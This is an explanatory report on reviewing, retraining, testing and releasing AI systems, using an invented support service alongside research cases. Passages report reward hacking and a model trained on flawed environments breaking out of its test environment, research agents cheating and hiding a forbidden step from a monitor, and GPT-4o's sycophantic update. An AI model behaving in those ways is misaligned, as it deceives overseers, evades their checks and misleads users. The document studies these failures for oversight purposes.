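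*Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Explanations reduce it only when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, and they can make people trust the machine more. The invented service could therefore show the reviewer the conversation and the payment record, take his verdict, and only then reveal the judge's reasons. He could then change his verdict, and the unit would keep both. Agreeing and disagreeing should take the same number of clicks.

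This will not solve the problem completely. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of people judging answers with access to an AI system they knew was usually but not always right. It concludes that giving such people meaningful help is difficult.

### Alert fatigue and Anthropic's environment review

The opposite danger is that reviewers stop taking flags seriously. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that false alarms often cause people to ignore an automatic aid. At the invented service, a reviewer who dismissed every flag from the judge unread would be right 86% of the time.

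Flags can outpace the people who judge them, as they did in Anthropic's review of its training environments, which did not cover live traffic. A person had to judge each flagged environment, and misconfigurations and reward hacks (ways for a model to earn its reward without doing the task) were appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them. Some reviewers dismissed correct flags. Fatigue is one possible reason, but the company does not explain why.

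Anthropic dealt with the backlog by freezing new work for about a month, starting in April. Environment owners used the time to test and repair their environments, and the company rebuilt its review process. Flagged environments could return to training only after they had been fixed and certified again.

To find out what could happen when flawed environments are not filtered out, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other simulated systems. None of the company's public models that it tested misbehaved as severely. The experiment used many flawed environments in one training run, so it does not measure the harm done by the few that reviewers wrongly let through. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws may have contributed to its models' break-ins at outside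 organisations, but has not established this.

When reviewers fall behind, the operator of a live service can stop releasing new versions, or hand refund requests to human staff, until they catch up, since it can't ask customers to wait a month. It can also require a written reason for every dismissal and have a second person check a sample of the dismissals.

### Disagreement and second opinions

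Two reviewers with the invented unit's error rates would agree on 88% of the cases they both read, if they made their mistakes independently. That sounds reassuring, but they would agree on 73% by chance alone because both call most cases good. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it comes to about 0.57, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

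Reading every case twice would double the work, but the unit can get much of the benefit by sending only the "poor" verdicts to a second reviewer, and to a third if the first two disagree. At the invented service, this would add about 440 reviews to the original 2,000. Good cases wrongly judged poor would fall from 86 to about 8, while confirmed failures would fall only from 237 to 231. If the unit were limited to 2,000 reviews in total, it would confirm about 190 failures. Either way, it would still miss failures that the first reviewer passed, so someone also has to recheck a sample of the passed cases.

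These figures depend on reviewers making different mistakes. At Breast Screen Victoria in Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. But Chen and Howe cite earlier work showing that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. Becker and colleagues say the evidence is inconclusive on whether double reading helps with rare targets.

Extra votes can even make matters worse. If each of three people is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

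p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This gives 94% at p = 0.85 but only 35% at p = 0.40. Epping and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier data from students classifying blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote of seven missed even more.

If two careful reviewers keep disagreeing about whether a late refund counts as poorly handled, the written standard is probably unclear. A third reviewer would only add another opinion, so the managers who wrote the standard should decide the question and add an example to it.

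## How reviewed cases are turned into corrections and retraining

After reviewers label a case and record its likely cause, the system owner decides what to change. Retraining is one option, and usually the slowest.

### Choosing a correction

| Correction | Cause it suits | Time to make | What it affects | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the data source | Bad input data | Hours to weeks | Every case that uses the record | Another program may rely on the old format |
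| Add or correct a document | Missing knowledge | Minutes to hours | Cases in which the search finds the document | It may contradict an older document |
| Change an instruction or rule | Wrong policy, or a model error that is easy to describe | Minutes to days | An instruction affects every reply, a rule only the cases that match it | Side effects on other cases |
| Move a threshold | Model errors that come with low confidence | Minutes | Cases near the threshold | Too many handovers, or too few |
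| Retrain | Model errors that no short rule describes | Days to weeks | Potentially every case | The model may get worse at other work |

The times are rough and leave out testing. Impossible requests have no row because the system made no mistake.

At the invented support service, the quickest protection against missing refunds is the rule that blocks any promise of a refund until the refund order exists. But the model still fails to place the order about 50 times a day, and a person has to finish the job each time. Retraining is worthwhile if that work costs more than retraining would, or if the same weakness appears in forms the rule does not cover.

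Card-fraud teams use both rules and retraining. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system modelled on one that a company they worked with uses every day. Investigators write rules by hand when a new kind of fraud appears, and remove rules that raise too many false alarms. They can't edit the statistical model, which learns from labelled payments and is usually retrained once, at the end of the day. The rules catch only kinds of fraud that investigators have already discovered, while the model can combine many small signs.

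Changing a language model's instructions can improve its performance considerably. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) presents Forge, a program that rewrites a system's instructions in response to its failures and writes new practice cases. Forge raised the average score on eight benchmarks by 16.5 points without changing the model's parameters.

Retraining did much better in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), which presents an automated agent for repairing safety failures. One of these failures was sycophancy, in which a model gives in when a user insists on something false. With 20 worked examples in its instructions, the model still failed on 35% of unfamiliar test cases, compared with 5.3% after retraining. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they do not show which correction is better in general. It still makes sense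 to try changing the instructions first, because that is easier to undo.

A team can also mistakenly retrain a model when something else caused the failure. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated retraining system that first separates failures that training can fix from those with an outside cause, such as a badly written instruction or a mismatched data format. When the system taught a model to summarise chat conversations, a tighter instruction helped more than any change to the training settings.

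### Why reviewed cases are a biased sample

Reviewers mostly see cases that were singled out for attention, and these differ from ordinary traffic. Suppose the invented service uses the hypothetical judge. Each day, reviewers read a random 2,000 of the 5,750 flagged cases and audit 1,000 of the 94,250 unflagged ones. If they make no mistakes, they find about 280 failures in these 3,000 cases, or 9%, although only 1% of all the day's cases went wrong. The judge had flagged all but about two of those failures.

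If these cases were used for training as they are, failures would make up far too much of the data. The model might learn to treat ordinary refund requests as suspicious, and it would learn almost nothing about the failures the judge misses.

The standard remedy is to give more weight to cases that had a small chance of review. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that grows as its answers get worse. The weighted loss is

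L = (1/N) × Σ ℓᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum runs over the reviewed cases, ℓᵢ is the model's loss on case i, πᵢ is the chance that the case had of being reviewed, and N is the number of all cases. A case with a one-in-ten chance of review counts ten times, because it stands in for about nine similar cases that nobody read.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 5,750 | 94,250 |
| Cases reviewed | 2,000 | 1,000 |
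| Chance of review | 34.8% | 1.06% |
| Weight of each reviewed case | 2.9 | 94 |
| Failures found | 278 | about 2 |
| Failures they stand for | 800 | about 200 |

With these weights, the 3,000 reviewed cases represent all 100,000, and failures again make up 1% of the total. If the unit wants the model to prioritize avoiding the most harmful mistakes, it can then multiply each failure's weight by the harm that failure does.

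However, weighting makes the results less precise. By a common approximation, the 3,000 weighted cases estimate failure rates across all traffic about as precisely as 1,100 cases drawn at random. Mistakes in the audit also matter more, since one wrong label on an unflagged case affects the results as much as 33 wrong labels on flagged ones. This is another reason to have a second person confirm every failure found in the audit.

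The method fails if reviewers work strictly from the top of a ranked queue. They read the top 2,000 flags, and the other 3,750 have no chance of review, so their weight would be one divided by zero. Raising the weights of the reviewed cases does not help. If the ranking puts every customs question near the bottom, the training data will have no flagged customs questions to weight more heavily.

Setting aside 100 reviews a day for randomly drawn flags also solves this problem. If reviewers read the top 1,900 flags and draw those 100 from the remaining 3,850, each top flag has a weight of 1 and each randomly drawn flag a weight of 38.5. The software must record each case's chance of review when it selects the case, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it from a queue that has since changed.

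### Late and selective labels in card fraud

Card-fraud teams have dealt with biased samples for years. A model scores each authorised payment, and investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards to ask whether they made the payments. These calls quickly produce a few labels, and the rest come from customers who dispute a charge, often weeks later. If nobody disputes a payment within a set time, the company assumes it was honest. Frauds that neither the model nor the cardholder noticed therefore enter the training data as honest payments. The invented service would make the same mistake if it assumed that every case without a complaint was handled well.

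Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied more than 75 million online card payments, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived a week late. Many earlier studies had assumed that every label was available the next day.

They trained one model only on the investigators' recent findings and another only on the late labels, then averaged the two:

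P = α × P(feedback) + (1 − α) × P(late), with α = 0.5

where each P is the probability of fraud according to one model. When they used one model for all the labels, the late ones swamped the investigators' findings because there were so many more of them. Keeping the two apart produced more precise alerts in both of their datasets. Even choosing the best α each day with hindsight barely improved on an equal split.

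The combined model also adapted better when the researchers joined payments from two different months to create a sudden change. Its precision fell by 7.7%, compared with 12.5% for a model that used only late labels.

However, weighting failed on the investigators' findings. The investigators were most likely to check the payments most likely to be fraudulent, so the weights reduced the influence of the cases the model needed to raise precise alerts. Weighting worked in a control test in which the researchers drew the labelled payments at random from those above 500 euros.

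How much weight to give reviewers' findings therefore depends on what the unit is retraining. They should count heavily for a detector that fills a short queue, because it has to be accurate about the most suspicious cases, but a system that answers every customer has to do well on ordinary cases too. The fraud model trained only on investigators' findings was by far the worst at ranking payments in general.

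Dal Pozzolo and colleagues doubted that investigators would agree to check payments chosen only because they looked informative, since each check would take time from a likely fraud. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, ten random checks a day would find about one fraud every 50 days. Later researchers were more willing to use investigators' time this way. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) also combines a feedback model with a late-label model, but it treats choosing which payments to check as active learning, in which the system selects cases partly for how useful their labels will be for training.

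In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation*, Deng (2026) goes further and gives every case a known chance of random audit. Deng also proves that past labels alone can't show that automatic decisions are safe today. Without some assumption about how fast things change, the same records fit both a current batch where every automatic decision is right and one where every automatic decision is wrong.

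Suppose the invented service wants to be 95% sure that the system fails on fewer than 2% of a certain type of case. If the failure rate hasn't changed since the audited cases were handled, 149 audits without a failure are enough. If the rate may have risen by one percentage point while the service waited for the labels, the service has to show that it was below 1%, which takes 299 audits without a failure.

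Deng tested the idea by simulating audits on public datasets. On one set of European card payments, with 10% of cases audited, there was enough evidence for some automatic decisions 25.4% of the time when labels arrived at once, but only 2.9% of the time when they were seven hours late. More auditing sometimes reduced people's work. With online payments and labels three days late, people had to review 27.0% of cases at an audit rate of 5%, 23.2% at 10%, and 37.6% at 30%. Too few audits left people to decide more cases themselves for lack of evidence, while too many took up the time that automation had saved.

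### Labels that a successful warning changes

A hospital warning system estimates which patients are about to deteriorate so staff can treat them early. When the treatment works, the emergency never happens, so a record that contains only the outcome looks the same as a record of a false alarm.

In a hypothetical hospital, 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra care. The system raises an alarm for 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, and staff prevent 60 of the 80 emergencies.

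| | True figure | What the outcomes suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in danger | 100 | 40 |
| Patients in danger among the 200 alarms | 80 | 20 |
| Precision | 40% | 10% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |

The system looks worse as the staff respond better. If the hospital retrains the model on these outcomes, the model will learn to treat the symptoms of the 60 rescued patients as harmless. The new version would raise fewer alarms for such patients, and some of the emergencies would return.

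Labels from before the hospital installed the system don't have this problem, but they become outdated. Doctors can instead read each patient's notes and judge whether the alarm was justified, though they may disagree with each other, and knowing how the case ended may sway them. Withholding a random share of alarms would give clean labels, but patients could die as a result. A less troubling option is to introduce the system one ward at a time, in random order, and compare wards that have it with those still waiting. At a minimum, the hospital has to record what staff did after each alarm. Naveed and colleagues cite a review by Andersen and colleagues that found little empirical evidence or practical guidance on monitoring the performance of AI in healthcare.

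The invented support service has a milder version of the problem. When the system hands over the duplicate charge, a human agent refunds it and the customer leaves satisfied. If the unit concludes from her satisfaction that the handover was unnecessary, the system will end up handing over fewer such cases. But unlike doctors, engineers can run the case again in a copy of the system to see what would have happened without the handover.

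### Retraining step by step

Suppose the missing refund orders turn out to be a model error, and the system owner decides to retrain.

The data scientist first groups the failures by what went wrong, because topic is a poor guide. In an example from Yuan and Qian, an agent had to follow every classical artist with at least 16 followers on a music service, but it missed one because it read only the first page of results. In a payments app, it accepted only two of ten qualifying requests for the same reason. Forge put both failures in one group, "incomplete paginated search". At the support service, the missing refunds might belong with missing address changes, if the model announces both without carrying them out.

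Before collecting training data, the data scientist should check that the weakness is real. Pioneer Agent does this by writing new cases that ought to trigger the failure and running them on the live model.

Next, reviewers write the right answer for each case, since a verdict of "poor" shows the model only what to avoid. For the duplicate charge, the right answer is to place the refund order, wait for confirmation and then tell the customer, so the training example has to include the actions as well as the reply. A second reviewer should check these answers, because a wrong "poor" verdict in the training data would teach the model to change good behaviour.

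A few hundred corrected refunds may still be too much alike. The unit can add similar cases, written by people or by another model. Yuan and Qian use four kinds, shown here with invented examples:

| Kind | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The same skill in a new setting | A customer paid twice for a subscription |
| Negative | A similar case that needs a different answer | Two charges belong to two separate orders |
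| Boundary | One changed fact that changes the answer | The bank has already reversed one of the charges |
| Stress | Distracting details | The duplicate charge comes up in a long complaint about a late parcel |

Without the negative and boundary cases, the model might learn to refund anyone who mentions two charges. In Forge, a separate agent with access to the same reference material checks each new case before adding it. Pioneer Agent pairs every difficult example with a similar one that has a different answer. When Pioneer Agent trained a spam filter, adding spam examples made the filter catch more spam but also block more legitimate messages, until the agent added examples of those too.

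The unit then mixes in ordinary cases that the system already handles well. Pioneer Agent's target mix is 40–60% corrected examples, 25–35% confusable ones and 10–20% from the model's earlier training data.

Many engineers then train the model using a low-rank adapter, a small set of added parameters, and leave the original parameters unchanged. Pioneer Agent starts from the original base model each time, so the behaviour of each new version depends on one dataset. If a version is worse, engineers can go back to the previous dataset without having to separate the effects of several rounds of training.

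The last step is to test the new version on cases it has not trained on. The unit has to set these cases aside before training begins, and should include some groups of failures that do not appear in the training data. Zhang and colleagues used 70% of their material for training, 20% for similar test cases and 10% for test cases of a clearly different kind.

### Forgetting and overfitting

The retraining data should include ordinary cases because a language model uses the same parameters for many tasks. Training on refunds changes parameters that also help with delivery questions, and if the data contains no delivery questions, the training loss doesn't penalize the model for getting worse at them. Researchers call a severe decline in old skills catastrophic forgetting.

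Refunds account for 750 of the invented service's 1,000 poorly handled cases a day. If retraining halved the failures on refunds but raised the failure rate on all other cases from 0.5% to 1.5%, it would prevent 375 failures a day and cause 500 new ones. A test that contained only refund cases would show the improvement but not the new failures.

Models differ widely in how easily they forget. Zhang and colleagues found training settings that worked for one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and tried them on another, Llama-3.1-8B. The second model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 46% to 12%. Their agent prevented this by making ordinary data 85% of the mix, but sycophantic failures then fell by only a little over two percentage points. The researchers recommend adding safety examples during the model's general training instead of afterwards, which a company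 that buys its model can't do.

Overfitting is a different problem, in which the model learns the particular examples in its training data without learning the skill behind them. It might handle every duplicate-charge case in the unit's files and still fail when a customer describes one in new words. Repeated rounds of retraining make this more likely, because the team keeps choosing whatever improves the model's score on the same known failures.

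A model can also look better on its makers' own tests than on outside ones. Sycophantic failures fell to about 5% on test cases that the A3 agent wrote, and from 68% to 42% on a published sycophancy test by other researchers. The tests differ in difficulty, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the repair was far from complete.

Pioneer Agent scores a new version on all the failures in the logs, but it also uses corrected versions of those failures as training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. In its main benchmark, the developers avoided this by holding back 30% of the cases for testing.

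### Scheduled and triggered retraining

A company can retrain on a schedule, such as nightly or monthly, or wait for a trigger, such as a drift alarm or a rise in confirmed failures. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider schedules better for gradual change and for labels that arrive in batches, and triggers better for abrupt change. They draw this view from the literature, since they updated their own models daily and did not test a trigger.

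Retraining on a schedule is easy to staff and doesn't depend on a detector to catch the change. But it produces new versions even when nothing needs fixing, each with its own risk of forgetting, and it trains on whatever bad labels have accumulated. Retraining on a trigger avoids needless versions, but a harmless change, such as the invented service's December rush of delivery questions, can set it off.

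Late labels weaken both. One of the fraud models learned from eight days of payments that were between 7 and 14 days old. After a sudden change, payments made since the change would take a week to enter its training data and two weeks to replace all the older ones. A trigger that fired on the first day would have retrained the model on the old pattern. The unit needs to collect new labels first, and may have to narrow the system's scope or add a rule while it waits.

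For the invented service, it seems reasonable to consider retraining once a month, or sooner if a confirmed group of failures passes a set size. The unit should skip a month when it has no failures that retraining could fix. Some changes need neither a schedule nor a trigger. If managers shorten the refund window, for example, they know in advance when the change takes effect and can update the policy document that day.

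### Pioneer Agent

Several groups have automated much of this procedure. Pioneer Agent, which Fastino Labs published in April 2026, retrains small language models that companies use for narrow jobs such as sorting requests. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the failure logs, groups the failures, builds the training data, runs the training and decides whether to keep the retrained model. By default, it keeps a retrained model only if that model scores at least 96% on the failures and breaks no more than two cases that used to work. It can lower the 96% threshold when it judges that training can't fix the remaining failures.

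Atreja and colleagues tested it on seven tasks with artificial logs that got worse in three stages. The share of "poisonous" examples, which would teach the model something wrong, rose from 15% to 40%. They compared it with naive retraining, which trained on everything once per stage and always kept the result. These are the scores on school mathematics problems with one of the models:

| Stage | Poisonous examples | Naive retraining | Pioneer Agent |
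|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 71.6% | 75.9% |
| 1 | 15% | 62.6% | 77.6% |
| 2 | 25% | 63.3% | 79.1% |
| 3 | 40% | 64.7% | 81.2% |

On a trivia task, naive retraining finished 43 points behind the other method, but its own score fell by less than one point, from 34.0% to 33.1%. On a science task, its score rose by about three points. The paper's summary describes the 43-point gap as a decline: naive retraining "degrades by up to 43 points".

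The comparison also favours Pioneer Agent over the naive method in other ways. Only Pioneer Agent could return to its previous version after a bad round, so its score could not fall. The researchers also assumed that half of the poisonous examples received wrong corrections.

A fairer test gave every method perfect labels. Pioneer Agent scored 72.2%, training on clean data alone scored 71.2%, and naive retraining scored about 64%. On 572 test questions, Pioneer Agent's one-point lead over training on clean data is about six questions, too few to mean much. Most of the gain over naive retraining seems to come from leaving out bad examples.

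This supports careful selection of training data, but it is weak evidence about a live service because the developers sell the technology and their logs came from public benchmarks rather than real customers. In two further trials with public data on the company's own platform, accuracy at recognising what a user wanted rose from 84.9% to 99.3%. It fell to 98.5% after a second round, and the agent reverted to the earlier version.

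### Anthropic's automated researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents invented the training methods themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small models: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

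Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the literature and earlier results, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any score. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program tested it on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated

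share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

It combined these shares using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not score well by improving results on one benchmark and neglecting the rest. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities on three other tests.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents trained against a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others, which is direct evidence of overfitting to a narrow set of known failures.

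The researchers also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

But only the agents could test and improve their ideas. The winning automated score was also the highest of about 150, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

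The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average human proposal or the best one. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six people's proposals closed 20% on average. In the same summary, the agents' best method is only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

Anthropic also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, agents based on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap with just over 2,000 training examples, compared with 72% for the released model. Both figures cover only the ten failures in the study, so they do not show that 2,000 examples could replace the rest of the company's alignment training.

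The monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 runs (2.4%). Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the reviewing software. The researchers excluded these runs. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because the current model still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

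The company lists other limits. The failures studied were narrower than those in real use, and some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. A method might have damaged an ability that nobody tested. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the related concern that automated research on hard-to-check problems could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This would leave developers falsely confident. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing failures that existing benchmarks can measure, but an oversight unit often starts without a benchmark. At the invented service, automated researchers could work on the missing refunds only after reviewers had discovered them and someone had written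 a test that looks for the refund order.

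## How a corrected system is tested and released

A correction can fix the failure that prompted it but make the system worse at something else, for example through forgetting during retraining. Before a new version replaces the old one, the oversight unit has to find out which cases each version gets right.

### Newly broken cases

Suppose a company uses a model to sort customers' messages by topic, and its engineers run the old version and a new one on the same 10,000 messages. These figures are invented:

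| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 |

The new version fixes 300 errors but breaks 200 cases that used to be right, so accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. Those 200 cases make up half of the new version's 400 errors, and an engineer who looked only at average accuracy would miss them.

The rate of newly broken cases is

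(cases the old version got right and the new version gets wrong) / (all cases tested)

which here is 200 / 10,000, or 2%. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls it the negative flip rate. Accuracy changes by the share of cases fixed minus the share newly broken, so the same one-point gain could come from fixing 100 errors and breaking nothing, or from fixing 500 and breaking 400.

New errors can do more harm than the old ones they replace. Employees know which messages the old version tends to misfile and may check them by hand, but they have no reason to check the 200 messages it always filed correctly.

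The problem arises because ordinary training, according to *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), lowers the probability of error over all cases but does not constrain what the model does with any particular one. Training on more data does not guarantee a solution either, and *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) applies the same measure to models trained on more data than their predecessors.

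Engineers can lower the rate by penalising the new version when it moves away from the old one on cases the old one got right:

L = Σ (ℓᵢ + λ × sᵢ × dᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ is the ordinary training loss on case i, dᵢ measures how far the new version's answer is from the old version's, and sᵢ is 1 if the old version was right and 0 if it was wrong. The engineers choose λ. If they set it too high, the new version will stay too close to the old one to fix much.

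Teams can also average the outputs of the old and new versions, or keep the old version for the types of case it handles better, but both options mean running two models. The simplest method is to train several candidates and, when choosing between them, count the cases each one gets wrong that the old version got right. A candidate with 95.9% accuracy and 0.5% new errors may be a better choice than one with 96% accuracy and 2% new errors.

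With language models, some cases look newly broken only because the model's answers vary randomly between runs. If both versions answer a certain question correctly nine times out of ten, a single run of each will show the old one right and the new one wrong 9% of the time. Engineers can measure this effect by running the old version twice and counting the cases it gets right the first time and wrong the second.

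### The store of past failures

The quickest check is to rerun old failures. Each time reviewers confirm a poorly handled case, the unit saves the case record as a test, with a condition that software can check. For the customer with the duplicate charge, the condition is that a refund order exists before the reply promises a refund. A test that checked for specific wording would fail good replies that are phrased differently.

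Engineers run each stored case several times on every new version in the test copy of the system, leaving out any cases the model trained on. Someone also has to maintain the store, because a policy change such as a shorter refund window would make some of the saved answers wrong.

Passing these tests does not prove that a failure is gone. If it still happens in a share p of relevant cases, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is about 5% when p is 3/n, so if the failure does not recur in n cases, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. For example, if the failure does not recur in 300 relevant cases, its rate is below about 1% with the same confidence.

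Engineers must test the corrected system on cases in which the failure could happen. The invented support service handles 50,000 refund cases a day and misses the refund order in 50 of them, or 0.1%. A test of 300 ordinary refund cases would have a 74% chance of finding no missing order even if engineers had corrected nothing.

Suppose all 50 failures occur among 1,000 duplicate-charge cases a day. The old version fails on 5% of these cases, so if the new version handled 300 of them without a failure, that would be strong evidence of improvement. Its failure rate could still be just below 1%, which would leave up to ten customers a day without their refund. To lower that limit to one customer a day, the engineers would need 3,000 cases without a failure. Running 30 cases ten times each does not count as 300 cases, because the runs are not independent.

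### A fresh random sample

The store contains only failures that somebody has already found. To look for new ones, the unit runs both the old and new versions on a random sample of recent cases. It draws the sample after training has finished so that none of those cases could have influenced the new version.

Only the cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong can show which is better. In the sorting example, only the new version is right in 300 cases, and only the old version is right in 200. The standard error of the difference is about the square root of 300 + 200, or 22, so a difference of 100 is very unlikely to be luck. In a sample of 1,000 messages with 30 fixed and 20 broken, the difference would be 10 and the standard error 7, so the new version might be no better.

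The unit should then break the results down by group, starting with the people a mistake would hurt most or those least able to notice and contest it. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 messages come from customers writing in a second language, and the old version sorted 95% of them correctly. If the new version fixes 10 of these messages and breaks 60, accuracy for this group falls to 85%, while accuracy for everyone else rises to 96.6% and the overall figure is still 96%.

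Each small group needs its own sample, larger than its share of a random one. If a random sample includes only 50 customers from a group and none of their cases goes wrong, the group's failure rate could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three. If the unit compares many groups, some will look worse by chance, so reviewers should read the broken cases before anyone rejects the version.

### Running beside the old version

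Next, the new version can go through shadow deployment, in which it processes live cases without affecting anyone. At the invented service, both versions would receive every customer message, but the customer would receive only the old version's reply, and the new version's refund orders would go to a dummy payment system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes shadow deployment as one possible way to confirm that a medical device based on generative AI works, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

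Running the old and new versions side by side exposes the new one to real traffic, including the late or missing records that engineers tend to leave out of test sets. It also saves reviewers time, since they need to read only the cases in which the two versions acted differently, such as when one ordered a refund and the other did not.

The comparison gets weaker after the first reply because the customer is responding to the old version. If the new version would have asked her a different question, there is no record of how she would have answered. Running the two versions side by side also can't show how customers react to the new one, because they don't see its replies.

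### Staged release and rollback

The new version first reaches real customers through a staged release. The invented service might start with 1% of its traffic, or 1,000 cases a day, then move to 10%, 50% and 100%. If the new version had a hidden fault that raised the failure rate from 1% to 3%, the first day would bring 20 extra poorly handled cases, compared with 2,000 if it had been released to everyone at once.

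The service should choose the 1% at random and keep each customer on one version throughout a conversation. It should compare the new version with the old one over the same days. Otherwise, a version released during the invented December rush, when more customers asked easy questions, would look better than November's even if it had changed nothing.

The unit needs a written limit on how many failures it will accept before stopping a release. For example, it could stop the release if reviewers find 20 or more failures in the first 1,000 cases. If the reviewers make no mistakes, this rule would stop a version with a 3% failure rate about 98% of the time, and would wrongly stop one with the usual 1% rate about once in 300 releases. With a written limit, reviewers don't have to argue with managers during a release about how many failures are too many, and whoever may block the release can cite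 the limit.

Rare faults take longer to detect. A fault that affects one case in 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing in the first 1,000 cases, but after a week at 10% of traffic it will have appeared about seven times. Outcomes such as reversed charges take even longer to appear, so a company that widens a release every day is relying on the signals that arrive fastest.

If the limit is passed, the unit rolls back to the old version. This is quick only if the old version is still running and engineers have rehearsed the switch. The old version may be unable to read records the new one saved, or its instructions may predate a change in the refund policy. Rolling back also restores the old version's faults. At the invented service, refund orders would go missing again, so engineers should keep the rule that blocks false promises until the new version has been shown to work.

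### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ran several of these checks on an update to GPT-4o and released it anyway. The updated model was sycophantic, or inclined to please people: it flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

OpenAI trains such a model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company's early assessment was that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been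 limiting sycophancy.

A model can learn to flatter users even if no one wants it to. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the reward, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.82 to 0.74. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.74.

OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update mostly looked good before release. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, found no problem. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for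 some time but had no test for it in the release process. It had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions, and chose to release it.

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began the release |
| Friday 25 | Completed it |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | Monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday saw that the behaviour was unacceptable |
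| Late on Sunday 27 | Changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap |
| Monday 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

The stopgap reduced much of the harm during the slower rollback. OpenAI took a day to complete the rollback to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

### User feedback as training data

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but the answer may still be false or bad for them, since people often like being agreed with. When a user gives a thumbs-up to bad advice, the result is a poorly handled case with a positive label. A thumbs-down is more useful because, as OpenAI notes, it usually means something went wrong, but it is better used as a flag for reviewers than as a direct reward.

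The A/B test had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn better ratings was likely to pass. A test can catch this kind of error only if it measures something that the training did not reward. The training did not reward the model for the expert testers' impressions, which was a reason to give those impressions more weight.

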